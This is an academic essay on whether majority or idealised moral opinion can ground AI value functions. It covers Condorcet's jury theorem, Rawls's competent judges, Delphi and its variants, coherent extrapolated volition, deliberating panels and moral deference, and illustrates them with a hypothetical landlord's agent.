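Other philosophers hold that moral facts depend on people's responses, but usually the responses they would have under better conditions, such as being fully informed and impartial. *Aggregating moral preferences* (Adler, 2016) examines "ideal-advisor" accounts, which hold that the idealised preferences of a community of advisors constitute the moral facts. Crowdworkers paid to label one-line descriptions are not ideal advisors, so their majority opinion is at best weak evidence of what ideal advisors would prefer. Predicting people's considered judgments would be a different proposal. Adler also asks what the moral facts would be if the idealised advisors still ranked the options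 differently. Designers who appeal to ideal advisors may therefore still have to combine conflicting rankings.

Expressivists think that "lockouts are wrong" expresses disapproval of lockouts rather than describing a fact. LaCroix and Luccioni observe that on a view like this, a test of an AI's ethics could only measure how well it matches people's attitudes. A predictor of majority opinion could do well on such a test, but reporting that most people disapprove of something is different from disapproving of it. An expressivist can say "most people approve of this, and it's wrong" without contradiction. Someone who builds an agent to follow the majority also expresses approval of doing so, and other people may not share that attitude. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false because there are no moral values for them to describe. If they are right, there are no moral facts for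 majority opinion to be evidence of.

Majority opinion settles what is right only on a rather crude form of relativism, and only after somebody has chosen which group's opinion counts. The claim that majority opinion is fallible evidence of what is right is much easier to defend. It is compatible with moral realism and with some views on which people create moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a vote can be evidence about a moral fact that a society has constructed, provided the society constructed it before the vote.

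### Oxen and juries

In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, and the contest became the standard example of an accurate crowd. Talat and colleagues argue that averaging moral views in the same way is a category error, because morality, unlike the weight of an ox, has no single answer that anyone can verify.

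If a moral question has no right answer, there is nothing for the average to approach. But a question can have a right answer that no instrument measures, and opinion can still be evidence about it. If most mathematicians think a conjecture is true, for example, that is some evidence for it even before anyone has a proof. Without a scale, though, we can't check how accurate the crowd has been. Talat and colleagues also call discrimination against Roma people unethical even where most people accept it. This seems to imply that the majority is mistaken, which it could hardly be if there were no right answer.

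Condorcet, who found that majority preferences can go round in a circle, also worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose that $n$ people, an odd number, each answer a yes-or-no question. Each has the same probability $p$ of being right, and one person's being right makes no difference to the chance that another is. Then the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

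If each judge is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority in a group of 25 is right 84.6% of the time (*Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, 1000-Word Philosophy, 2022). In a group of 101, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so it would be far safer to ask one person.

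The size of the majority matters too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a particular majority is right as

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

where $d$ is the margin in votes. Fourteen judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct group decision 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. With a margin of one vote, the formula reduces to $p$. A 2–1 vote is therefore worth exactly as much as one person's word. For judges who are right 60% of the time, even a unanimous vote of three is right only 77% of the time.

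These small numbers apply to Delphi because, according to *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Jiang and colleagues had three crowdworkers check each of the model's outputs for plausibility and took the majority view as correct. Most labels in the training data come from one person's rule, so the theorem gives no reason to think they are more reliable than that person.

With large crowds, the formula gives absurdly high confidence that the majority is right. If 10,000 people split 51% to 49%, the margin is 200 votes. If each person is right 60% of the time, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in a billion billion billion. A poll can't justify that much certainty about a question like abortion, so at least one of Condorcet's assumptions must fail for such questions.

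The Condorcet jury theorem assumes that voters are competent, meaning that a voter's probability $p$ of being right is above one half. Guessing would make a voter right half the time, but a systematic prejudice can make people do worse than that. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, concludes that, before any evidence about the voters, majority rule in a large group will almost surely fail to be competent. Evidence of competence could change that estimate, but it is hard to get for moral questions without known correct answers. Researchers can at least test whether irrelevant factors change people's verdicts. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such experiments, concludes that they do for some people in some cases, and that how worrying this is depends on how many people and cases are involved.

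### Shared upbringing and shared prejudice

The other assumption is independence, and secret ballots don't guarantee it. Two people who have never met may make the same mistake because they grew up with the same stories, went to similar schools or read the same newspapers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and notes that they usually push people towards the same errors.

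Suppose that on three-quarters of moral questions people's upbringing guides them well, and each person is right 70% of the time. On the remaining quarter a shared prejudice misleads them, and each is right 30% of the time. Overall, each person is right 60% of the time, the same as the judges in the earlier example, whose majority was right 98% of the time. But a majority of 101 of these people is right only about 75% of the time, because it is almost always right where upbringing helps and almost always wrong where the prejudice misleads them. Adding more people with the same prejudice would not raise that figure.

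A bigger margin doesn't help either if we can't tell whether the prejudice affects the question. We should then be no more than about 75% confident in the majority, whether it wins by a hundred votes or a million. Dietrich and Spiekermann have proved a general version of this result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. As a group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that circumstances make its members more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the chance that circumstances make them equally likely to be right or wrong.

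People also copy one another. Hill and Garner, in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, cite studies of conformity to argue that agreement among people who display their moral views in public may be weak evidence of what is right. In one American study, 30.4% of respondents hid their opposition to affirmative action when asked directly, and in another 31% hid a wish to restrict immigration. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, people made errors 1% of the time on their own and 37% of the time after several actors had agreed on a wrong answer. A later review found that whether the group would learn a person's answer made no significant difference to conformity. Hill and Garner take this to mean that many people sincerely came to believe the group. If so, their answers still added no new evidence about the lines.

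Crowdworkers who label cases in private face less of this pressure. They can still give the answers they think the people paying them want, and privacy doesn't remove the influence of norms they absorbed before they started work.

Some researchers now pool the moral judgments of language models instead. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines several models' judgments into a collective one, then realigns the models that deviate significantly from it. But models that learned from much the same text don't form their judgments independently, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent opinions. Realigning a dissenting model is also an improvement only if the collective judgment was right.

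Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony*, argues for caution about deferring to the majority even where Condorcet's conditions hold. If you saw a car go through a red light, but most of the other witnesses, who had just as good a view, say the light was green, it seems sensible to conclude that you were mistaken. But if you think abortion is a grave wrong, and most people you consider equally informed and impartial disagree, Pettit thinks you should not change your mind for that reason alone, even assuming there is a fact about whether it is wrong.

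The difference, on Pettit's account, is that a belief about a traffic light stands more or less alone, while a belief about abortion is tied to many others, including beliefs about killing and about who counts as a person. If you change only the belief about abortion, it will conflict with the rest. If you adopt the majority's view on all of them, those views may contradict each other. If you change one belief and adjust the others to fit, the result depends on which one you changed first.

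An agent that takes all its verdicts from a predictor adopts the majority's view on everything, including its contradictions. Pettit finds it safer to defer only to large majorities. If 70% of people accept one claim and 70% accept another, at least 40% must accept both, so at most 60% can reject the combination. Someone who deferred only to majorities of at least 70% would therefore never accept both claims but reject their combination. The threshold has to rise as the number of connected claims grows. Designers could use a rule like this to veto plans that nearly everyone condemns, but not to rank contested ones.

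### Slavery, homosexuality and the Roma

History has clear examples of the quarter of moral questions on which the crowd goes wrong. Talat and colleagues cite the defence of slavery in the 19th century and homophobia in the 20th, and they quote John Stuart Mill's remark that "the universal belief of one age of mankind" can seem absurd to a later age. They also cite a current example, prejudice against Roma people, which is common in much of Europe and shared by most of the population in some areas. A predictor trained on representative opinion from those areas would probably learn this prejudice.

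In South Carolina in 1860, enslaved people made up more than half of the population. A poll of everyone living there might well have condemned slavery, whereas a poll of those whose opinions counted at the time would have approved of it. The majority's error on slavery was therefore partly a result of excluding people. Including everyone doesn't make majority opinion reliable in general, however, because gay people and Roma are minorities almost everywhere, and the majority can outvote them even in a perfectly representative sample.

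Moral change creates a further problem for an agent that acts on a fixed set of opinions. An agent deciding whether to rent an apartment to two men who live as a couple might use a predictor trained on American opinion in 1955. The predictor would give the plan a low score because most people at the time would have objected. More accurate training would not help, since the score is low because the predictor has learned those opinions well.

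Reformers then start to change people's minds. If the labels record only the most common verdict on each case, a rise in approval from 5% to 45% does not change the training data, even if the developers collect new labels every year. If the labels record shares of opinion, the couple's score rises, but they still lose the flat to any less controversial applicant. Retraining only lets a model follow changes in opinion. Meanwhile, by turning gay couples away from flats and jobs, agents like this one would have helped to preserve the opinions that the developers were measuring, because fewer neighbours and colleagues would have met these couples and perhaps come to accept them.

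This objection assumes that the later opinions were better and not just different. A strict relativist can't easily say so, since by the standards of 1955 the change was for the worse. Talat and colleagues describe the older views as "now widely considered unacceptable", which is itself an appeal to what most people think. But the case against slavery doesn't depend on its current unpopularity. It rests on what slavery did to the people it held, and abolitionists could give that reason while they were still a minority. A score that records only how many people agree would have given their reason no weight until it had persuaded others. (Talat and colleagues also think that debate is essential to ethics, which is a separate objection.)

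### What defenders of the majority can say

The hard cases are not typical. An agent that works for a landlord will mostly choose between things like a polite letter and a rude one, and people who disagree about abortion agree about most of these choices. On such questions, majority opinion may be very good evidence of what is right. Nearly everyone, including most landlords, would say that a repayment schedule is better than changing the locks while the tenant is at work. When people with opposed interests reach the same verdict, self-interest is less likely to explain it. Slavery was different because the people whose opinions counted did not include those who suffered from it.

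A rough test for trusting a majority is whether the people an action would harm are among those judging it, and whether the others judging it regard them as equals. An agent can't tell this from the score, because approval could be 95% whether or not these conditions hold, so someone would have to supply that information separately.

A related reply appeals to moral universals. If people in very different societies agree, one country's schools or newspapers can't explain their agreement. The Moral Machine pooled choices from visitors all over the world, so the strongest preferences it recorded are better evidence than a poll of one country would be.

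Even agreement across the whole species can reflect a shared bias. Every visitor who preferred to save humans over animals was human. That doesn't make the preference wrong, but the number of votes is poor evidence for it. Wide agreement on sparing more lives is more convincing, because no obvious group of voters benefits at another's expense.

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five language models vote on 1,000 Moral Machine dilemmas and then debate those on which they disagreed. The collective decisions after debate were further from human preferences than the initial votes, with an average gap of 0.315 compared with 0.209, largely because the models had converged on simple rules such as always saving humans. Todorov and colleagues call this a worsening of moral alignment, though they add that their measure is comparative and does not capture moral quality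 in an absolute sense. Moving away from the crowd's graded preferences made the decisions morally worse only if those preferences were better than the simple rules.

Perhaps the best reply is that every alternative also depends on fallible people. Philosophers choose moral principles and diplomats draft lists of human rights, and Kim and colleagues report that ethicists are not immune to bias. Romaniega Sancho proposes giving more weight to voters who seem to reason better, but somebody has to decide who those voters are. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, thinks there are fatal obstacles to defending majorities with Condorcet's theorem, but also opposes giving power to a wise elite. In later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund argues that even if some people are wiser than others, nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt,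 and those left out could rightfully object to being ruled by them.

That is a good reason not to replace the crowd with a committee of ethicists, but a weaker reason for making predicted opinion an agent's only goal. Fallible sources are most useful when they can correct one another, as when a principle exposes a popular prejudice or a popular reaction reveals that a principle has absurd consequences. An agent with only one source gets no such correction. In a Carnegie Council essay, Colin Allen and Brett Karlan similarly complain that Delphi's developers overlooked two decades of work on why neither learning from people's judgments nor programming in principles would be enough alone.

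## Considered and idealised judgment in place of raw opinion

Someone who accepts all this can still defend the proposal by changing what the model predicts. The landlord's agent would use the verdicts people would reach after learning the facts, hearing from the tenant and thinking the matter over, instead of their reactions to one sentence about a lockout. These verdicts should contain fewer careless mistakes than first reactions, and perhaps less prejudice. Delphi's method comes from a philosopher who wanted judgments of this kind.

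### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable method for settling conflicts between people's interests. He proposed to look for moral principles by studying the verdicts of competent judges, just as inductive logicians look for rules for weighing evidence by studying how careful investigators do it.

A competent judge needs no more than normal intelligence and an average adult's knowledge of the world, but must know the particular facts of the case. The judge must be reasonable, which means looking for reasons on both sides, staying open to new ones and trying to allow for one's own prejudices. A competent judge must also understand what the competing interests mean to the people who have them, either from experience or by imagining each interest as the judge's own. Rawls left moral opinions out of this definition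 because he wanted to support principles by showing that competent judges follow them. That would be circular if judges counted as competent because they held those principles.

Even a competent judge's verdict counts only if it is "considered". Rawls lists seven conditions for this, and the first row below covers two of them.

| Rawls's condition | The Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| The judge risks nothing by the verdict and has nothing to gain from it | Largely met: workers had no stake in the cases |
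| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one | Partly met: Reddit and Dear Abby supplied many everyday conflicts, but other cases are invented |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak | Not met: workers saw a short description and heard from nobody |
| The judge feels certain | Mostly unknown: Social Chemistry's workers estimated how many people would agree, which is a different thing |
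| Competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places | Mostly unchecked: most items carry one person's verdict |
| The judge does not get the verdict by systematically applying ethical principles | Partly met: in Moral Stories, a given norm fixed the label |

The lack of a hearing matters most in the landlord's case. The tenant may have lost a job, or may be withholding rent because the landlord won't repair the heating, and either fact could change a careful person's verdict. Rawls thinks a judge who doesn't know the relevant facts can decide justly "only by chance".

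The rule against applying principles prevents another circularity, since a verdict that somebody derived from a norm can't be evidence for that norm. Many of the workers who labelled Delphi's data may well have been competent judges by Rawls's undemanding standard, but Jiang and colleagues had no way to select the ones who were. They took over the labels of the existing datasets as they stood, without direct access to the people who had written them.

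Rawls also hoped to extract from considered judgments an "explication", a short list of principles in ordinary language that would lead any competent person to the same verdicts, case by case. Delphi goes straight from old verdicts to new ones without stating any principles. This difference matters because Rawls tests the principles themselves. Competent judges must be able to accept them after open discussion, and the principles must help to settle hard cases and sometimes prevail over considered judgments that conflict with them. In Rawls's example, people often blame others for traits those others could not have chosen to be without. When someone points out that this breaks a rule they accept, many withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

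### Reflective equilibrium

According to Jiang and colleagues, Rawls added top-down principles in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) after seeing that judgments alone could carry shared prejudices. He had already let principles overrule some judgments in his 1951 paper, but in the book he made this two-way correction central to his method and named it reflective equilibrium. A person starts from considered judgments, looks for principles that fit and explain them, and revises whichever seems less credible until the two agree.

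The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which only uses principles to tidy up a person's initial judgments, from the wide version that Rawls endorsed. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. They may have to give up any of their initial judgments. Nobody can finish this process, because there are always more principles and arguments to consider, but people can get further than they have.

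In reflective equilibrium, a principle affects the result only if the person deliberating comes to accept it. Each person therefore reaches their own equilibrium, and the method doesn't guarantee that any two people will reach the same one. A designer who wanted to predict judgments in equilibrium would still have to decide whose equilibrium to predict.

Rawls would exclude hesitant judgments from the starting set, but critics answer that this can increase the distortion it is meant to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with firm far-right commitments who also has a vague, unconfident sense that equality matters. Filtering for confidence would remove that sense before the person has found any principle that might support it. Dataset builders run a similar risk when they leave out disputed cases, as the ETHICS team did, or keep only the most common verdict.

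Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi supplies the judgments for reflective equilibrium but not the principles that should correct them. They tried two ways of adding some correction.

### The human-rights test and Delphi+

Jiang and colleagues first measured the prejudice. They wrote 38 sentence templates based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "[identity] have the right to equal pay", and combined each with 213 social identities to produce 8,094 statements. They assumed that every group should have every right and counted any departure as evidence of bias.

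Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or roughly 105. The failure rate was highest, at about 6%, for groups defined by social and economic status, such as poor and homeless people. Delphi did not fail on any statements about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall failure rate fell to 0.2%, or about 16 statements.

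Some of the original failures may therefore not reflect prejudice. "People from North Korea have the right to" do something can mean that they are morally entitled to it or that their government allows it, and disagreement is often correct on the second reading. Jiang and colleagues interpret the gap as a tension between the world as it is and as it ought to be. This sensitivity to wording is still a problem for an agent that relies on the score, because one added word removed more than four-fifths of the failures. The test also covers only general statements about rights. A model could agree that homeless people should have the right to own property and still approve of a plan to throw away a homeless man's tent.

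To reduce the failures, the team trained an improved model called Delphi+. They selected 78,131 queries that visitors had typed into the public demo. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities such as religion and nationality. At least three annotators saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. This produced about 200,000 additional question-and-answer pairs. Delphi+ failed on 0.7% of the statements in their original wording and on 0.1% when they were worded with "should".

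Delphi+ still learns from crowd judgment, since crowdworkers supplied the new labels. Jiang and colleagues chose the questions, which they call an approximation to top-down guidance. This probably worked because Delphi had been doing worse than its own crowd. The original data contained few questions of this kind, so the model relied on associations it had picked up elsewhere, and people who considered the questions directly gave better answers. In terms of the four premises, the new labels brought the prediction closer to crowd judgment but could not correct a prejudice that the new annotators shared. Showing annotators Delphi's answer may also have led some to accept a verdict they would not have given unprompted.

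### Ten rules from Bernard Gert

The other correction does use principles. DelphiHYBRID combines Delphi's verdicts with ten rules based on the work of the moral philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It works in four steps:

1. Another language model, GPT-3, paraphrases the event, and a parser splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
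2. Delphi gives a verdict on the event, its paraphrases and its parts. Separately, a commonsense model lists likely causes and effects of the event. A program searches this list for morally important terms and applies the ten rules to what it finds.
3. The system links every pair of verdicts that conflict logically.
4. It discards some verdicts to reduce the conflicts, then takes a majority vote among the rest.

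Discarding verdicts is an optimisation problem. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the system keeps verdict $i$ and 0 if it drops it, and let $w_i$ be the verdict's weight. The system maximises

$$\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\qquad x_{ij}\le 2-x_i-x_j$$

where the second sum covers the conflicting pairs, and each $x_{ij}$ is 0 or 1. A pair earns its point unless the system keeps both verdicts. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on the parts and those from the rules have a weight of 1.

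Suppose Delphi's verdict on "performing genocide if it creates jobs" is approval, and four other verdicts, each of weight 1, conflict with it. Keeping the four and dropping the approval scores 4 + 4 = 8. Keeping the approval and dropping the four scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the approval is dropped. With three opposing verdicts, the two options would tie at 6.

DelphiHYBRID was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of morally charged queries from the demo that were difficult for Delphi, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank cases. Its graph of verdicts also shows where the final answer came from.

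Jiang and colleagues chose Gert's list of rules because Gert was trying to describe the morality that thoughtful people already use. They say the choice isn't an endorsement and other rules would also fit. They also chose the terms that trigger each rule, and set the weights to whatever worked best on development data. Yet in the 2021 Delphi paper they had given two reasons for avoiding top-down rules. One was that AI "at least in its current form" could not apply abstract principles, a limitation that language models have since largely overcome. The other was that scientists alone should not choose society's moral principles, and that reason applies just as much to the choice of Gert's list.

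So DelphiHYBRID's verdicts are no longer purely crowd judgment, but they are still scored against it. For each difficult query, Jiang and colleagues asked five annotators and took the majority verdict as the right answer. A rule improved the score only when it moved the system towards that majority. If the rule "do not cause pain" had correctly overruled a popular prejudice, the test would have counted the verdict as an error. The 3.7% gain is evidence that rules can help predict opinion on unusual cases, but it can't show that they corrected opinion.

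The procedure also differs from reflective equilibrium in that it never revises its rules. The system can ignore a rule's verdict on one case, but the rule stays the same however many sensible verdicts it conflicts with. Revising it would require a person to examine the conflicts and decide whether the rule or the verdicts are mistaken.

### Ideal observers and extrapolated wishes

Some philosophers idealise the judge much further than Rawls did. Ideal observer theories hold that an action is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it. The best-known version is Roderick Firth's, from 1952. As EPFL summarises it, Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, can perceive or imagine everything relevant ("omnipercipient"), is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. The observer's knowledge excludes moral facts because it would be circular to define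 rightness in terms of someone who already knows what is right. Rawls left opinions out of his definition of a competent judge for the same reason.

A common objection is that nobody could know how an ideal observer would react. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we don't need to occupy the observer's position to predict its reactions, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. A well-informed person of decent character will predict correctly in most cases. We can be confident, for example, that an ideal observer would react badly to torture. Kawall adds that a person can know something without being certain of it or able to prove that they know it.

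That is a good defence of ideal observer theory as an account of what rightness is, which is how Kawall intends it. But before developers let an agent act on predictions of an ideal observer's verdicts, they need evidence that the predictions are reliable, particularly in cases where the ideal observer and ordinary people would disagree. Someone may gain knowledge from a reliable method without knowing that it is reliable, but that doesn't justify putting a system into use.

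In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes giving a superintelligent AI a goal based on people's idealised wishes. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If a helper knows this and hands over box A, Fred gets the box he asked for but not the diamond he wanted. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to humanity. The AI would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agree.

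This is a long way from polling, even on idealised opinions. A weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and settled preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also describes three ways in which an extrapolation can go wrong:

- Spread: the result is unpredictable, for instance because it depends on choices people haven't made yet.
- Muddle: the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
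- Distance: the result is so remote from people's present views that they would need a long education to accept it, or could not understand it at all.

When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky also suggests that a distant extrapolation should carry more weight as a reason against an action than as a reason for one, although by publication he had come to regard such rules as optional. This caution would suit a veto on the landlord's agent better than a value function, which is needed to choose plans.

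Idealising people's wishes is meant to address the problem of the 1955 predictor. Yudkowsky wants the AI to anticipate when people would come to look back on a normal practice with horror, as they now do on slavery. But programmers still have to write the first procedure for extrapolating wishes, and Yudkowsky concedes that different starting procedures might lead to different results. Which people's values to extrapolate is also disputed. He further warns against extrapolating other people's wishes in ordinary life. If someone has heard an argument and still disagrees, he thinks a friend should accept that, because people are too unreliable at extrapolating others' wishes and too inclined to interfere.

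### Verdicts that nobody has given

A predictor learns from verdicts on past cases, and the people who gave those verdicts had limited knowledge and ordinary prejudices. Nobody has given ideal verdicts, so there are none to use for training or testing a model that is meant to predict idealised judgment.

Yudkowsky avoids the dilemma because his scheme relies on an AI that is already generally intelligent, not on a trained predictor in this sense. The AI works from detailed models of people's minds, possibly complete readouts of their brains. He admits that the technical problem may be too hard, or even ill-defined.

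Developers could instead try to learn how judgments change as people become better informed. Suppose 30% of people approve of telephoning the tenant's employer at first, 20% after reading the tenant's account, and 15% after an hour's discussion. A model trained on many such shifts could estimate what people would think after a year of study. Developers could easily check its estimates for the first hour, but nobody could check those for the year, and a new fact about the landlord could reverse the trend. Asking a language model to answer as a fully informed and impartial observer has the same problem, because the developer has no such observer's answers to compare with the model's.

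The dilemma is sharpest when the idealisation is extreme. Rawls's judges and the people who would judge in his favourable conditions are all real people, so developers can collect verdicts like theirs, but not as many as 1.7 million.

### Deliberating panels

One way to obtain considered judgments is to assemble panels of a dozen people. The members would receive the facts of a case, hear from and question those involved, discuss the matter, and then vote in private. The developers would train a predictor on the panels' verdicts instead of first reactions.

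Using panels may be affordable because they would not have to judge the whole Norm Bank. Twelve people spending an hour on every item would need 20 million hours, but Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of the examples, about 1,400 cases. Panels could judge that many in 16,800 hours, which would cost about $250,000 if members earned $15 an hour. A model trained on panel verdicts may need more examples, though, because Delphi's underlying language model had already learned a good deal of ordinary opinion from text, and verdicts that change after a hearing may be harder to learn.

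Discussion can reveal biases that people miss in themselves. Kawall quotes the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's observation that other people may notice someone's covert racism when that person can't. This only works if at least one participant doesn't share the bias. A panel drawn from a town where nearly everyone distrusts Roma people might discuss a Roma tenant for a day without anyone questioning that distrust. Adding Roma members or hearing from the tenant would help, but the organisers would have to know in advance whom to include.

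Recent experiments show that discussion can bring people closer together. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked small groups in Britain for their written opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted statements for each group and revised them in response to members' criticisms. Members generally preferred the revised statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. It is harder to say whether their views also became more accurate, since the questions had no agreed answers. When Todorov and colleagues had language models debate moral dilemmas, the models also converged, but on simple rules that took them further from human preferences.

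Panel members who have persuaded one another no longer give independent verdicts. Developers could recover some independence by putting the same case to five separate panels and keeping only the verdicts on which most panels agreed. This would come close to Rawls's requirement that considered judgments be stable. But it would cost five times as much, and panels from the same society could still share its prejudices.

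A predictor trained this way would probably judge the landlord's plans better than Delphi, but it would still rely on the agent's description of them. The panels' verdicts on earlier evictions depended on what the tenants told them. This tenant has not had a hearing, so the predicted verdict is a guess at what people would conclude after one.

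## Verdicts without reasons or anyone to answer for them

Suppose the guess is right and well-informed people would have approved of the agent's plan. The agent phones the tenant's employer, who agrees to deduct the arrears from the tenant's wages. When the tenant asks why, the only answer is still the score of 0.97. Critics of moral judgment predictors object that such a verdict comes without reasons, that the tenant can't argue with it, and that nobody is answerable for it. These objections are separate, since a system could give the tenant excellent reasons but allow no appeal, and a landlord could accept full responsibility without being able to explain the decision.

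### What a bare verdict leaves out

As an argument, the complaint about reasons runs as follows:

1. To reuse a verdict, a person or an agent needs to know whether it carries over to a case that differs in some way.
2. Whether it carries over depends on which features of the first case made the action right or wrong.
3. A label or a score doesn't identify those features.
4. So a verdict alone is a poor guide to any other case.

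If the predictor had marked the telephone call as wrong, that label would fit several explanations. The call might be wrong because it reveals a private debt, because the tenant could lose a job over it, or because the landlord gave no warning. A letter to the employer would be just as bad if the problem is privacy, while a text message the day before might be enough if the problem is the lack of warning.

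Reasons also help people spot bad verdicts. In a Carnegie Council interview, Colin Allen recalls that Delphi condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children. Presumably the adverb was responsible. Anyone who saw that reason would reject the verdict, but in an unfamiliar case, people who saw only "it's wrong" couldn't tell the same mistake from a sound verdict.

The agent can ask about the changed case too, which weakens the argument for anyone who can query the predictor freely. Delphi's three verdicts on killing a bear, for example, together show that its output depends on the purpose. A user could also remove facts from a description one at a time to see when the verdict changes. With ten facts this takes ten extra queries, although checking every combination would take 1,024. But this method can only find features that somebody put in the description. If the agent never mentioned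 that the tenant was withholding rent over broken heating, removing facts won't reveal that the heating matters.

A system that asks questions might find out about the heating. ClarifyDelphi, a 2023 system built around Delphi, asks for details before it judges, and its training rewards questions whose answers could change the verdict. Asking "Did the landlord warn the tenant?" obtains a fact and indicates that the fact matters. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models in *Beyond Verdicts*, and found only three that examined whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

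DelphiHYBRID, the version of Delphi that checks verdicts against one another and against ten moral rules, partly addresses the complaint. Anyone can inspect its graph to see, for example, that a rule against causing pain helped overturn Delphi's approval of a plan. The system uses this graph to produce its answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards may not reflect how the answer was reached. But many of the verdicts in the graph come from Delphi itself, and those still lack reasons.

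### Acting rightly because a device said so

Philosophers were arguing about moral verdicts given without reasons well before Delphi. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Few people mind depending on a phone to find a restaurant, but depending on one to learn whether eating meat is acceptable seems worse. Howell thinks this is so even if there are objective moral truths and the app reports them correctly. Doubts about the source don't explain the difference. Someone with amnesia who discovers that they used to think abortion wrong has no special reason to distrust their former self, but it would still be odd for them to readopt the belief just because they once held it.

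Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, offers an explanation that separates knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. Let $p$ be a moral claim, $q$ the reason why it is true, and $p'$ and $q'$ a similar claim and its reason. Someone who understands why $p$ can usually:

1. follow another person's explanation of why $p$;
2. explain why $p$ in their own words;
3. conclude that $p$ from $q$;
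4. conclude that $p'$ from $q'$;
5. give $q$ as the explanation when told that $p$;
6. give $q'$ as the explanation when told that $p'$.

A reliable app could give someone knowledge of $p$, but the abilities take practice, as riding a bicycle does. The fourth and sixth abilities concern similar cases, so this account also explains why a verdict given without reasons is hard to apply to other cases.

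Hills tests the account on a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because somebody said that doing so is right. The advice could equally come from a device. The shopkeeper may mean well, but on Hills's view the action, though right, lacks moral worth, because the shopkeeper isn't responding to what makes it right, such as the fact that the money belongs to the customer. McGrath (2026), in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, defends a similar explanation, that pure deference leaves people unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Deference also has a practical disadvantage. If a customer leaves a wallet on the counter, this shopkeeper has to consult the device again, whereas one who understands why short-changing people is wrong can work out what to do.

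Several philosophers think this judges deference too harshly. Hills reports Markovits's objection that a patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommends it seems to act rightly for a good reason, even without knowing how the medicine works. Hills also discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising the subtler kinds. Jones thinks Peter should accept the word of women who do recognise them, even when he can't see their reasons, and Hills agrees that people with poor judgment sometimes do better to follow someone else's. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, disputes the account itself and argues that moral understanding just is the ability to know right from wrong. Even on that view, a shopkeeper who can tell right from wrong only with a device in hand has little moral understanding.

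Howell finds some kinds of deference more troubling than others. Relying on someone else for the facts, such as whether an animal can suffer, seems harmless. Letting a priest weigh your own values for you is more troubling, and adopting a new value on the priest's word is the most troubling. A user of Delphi can't tell which kind of deference they are relying on. Delphi's verdict on letting a child touch a socket with a coin combines knowledge about electricity with the annotators' view of what adults owe children, but the output is a single phrase.

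Much of this debate is about people's characters, so it counts more against a device that advises people than against an agent's value function. The landlord's agent has no moral worth to lose by following a score. But the practical drawback still applies, because the agent also has to deal with the wallet on the counter.

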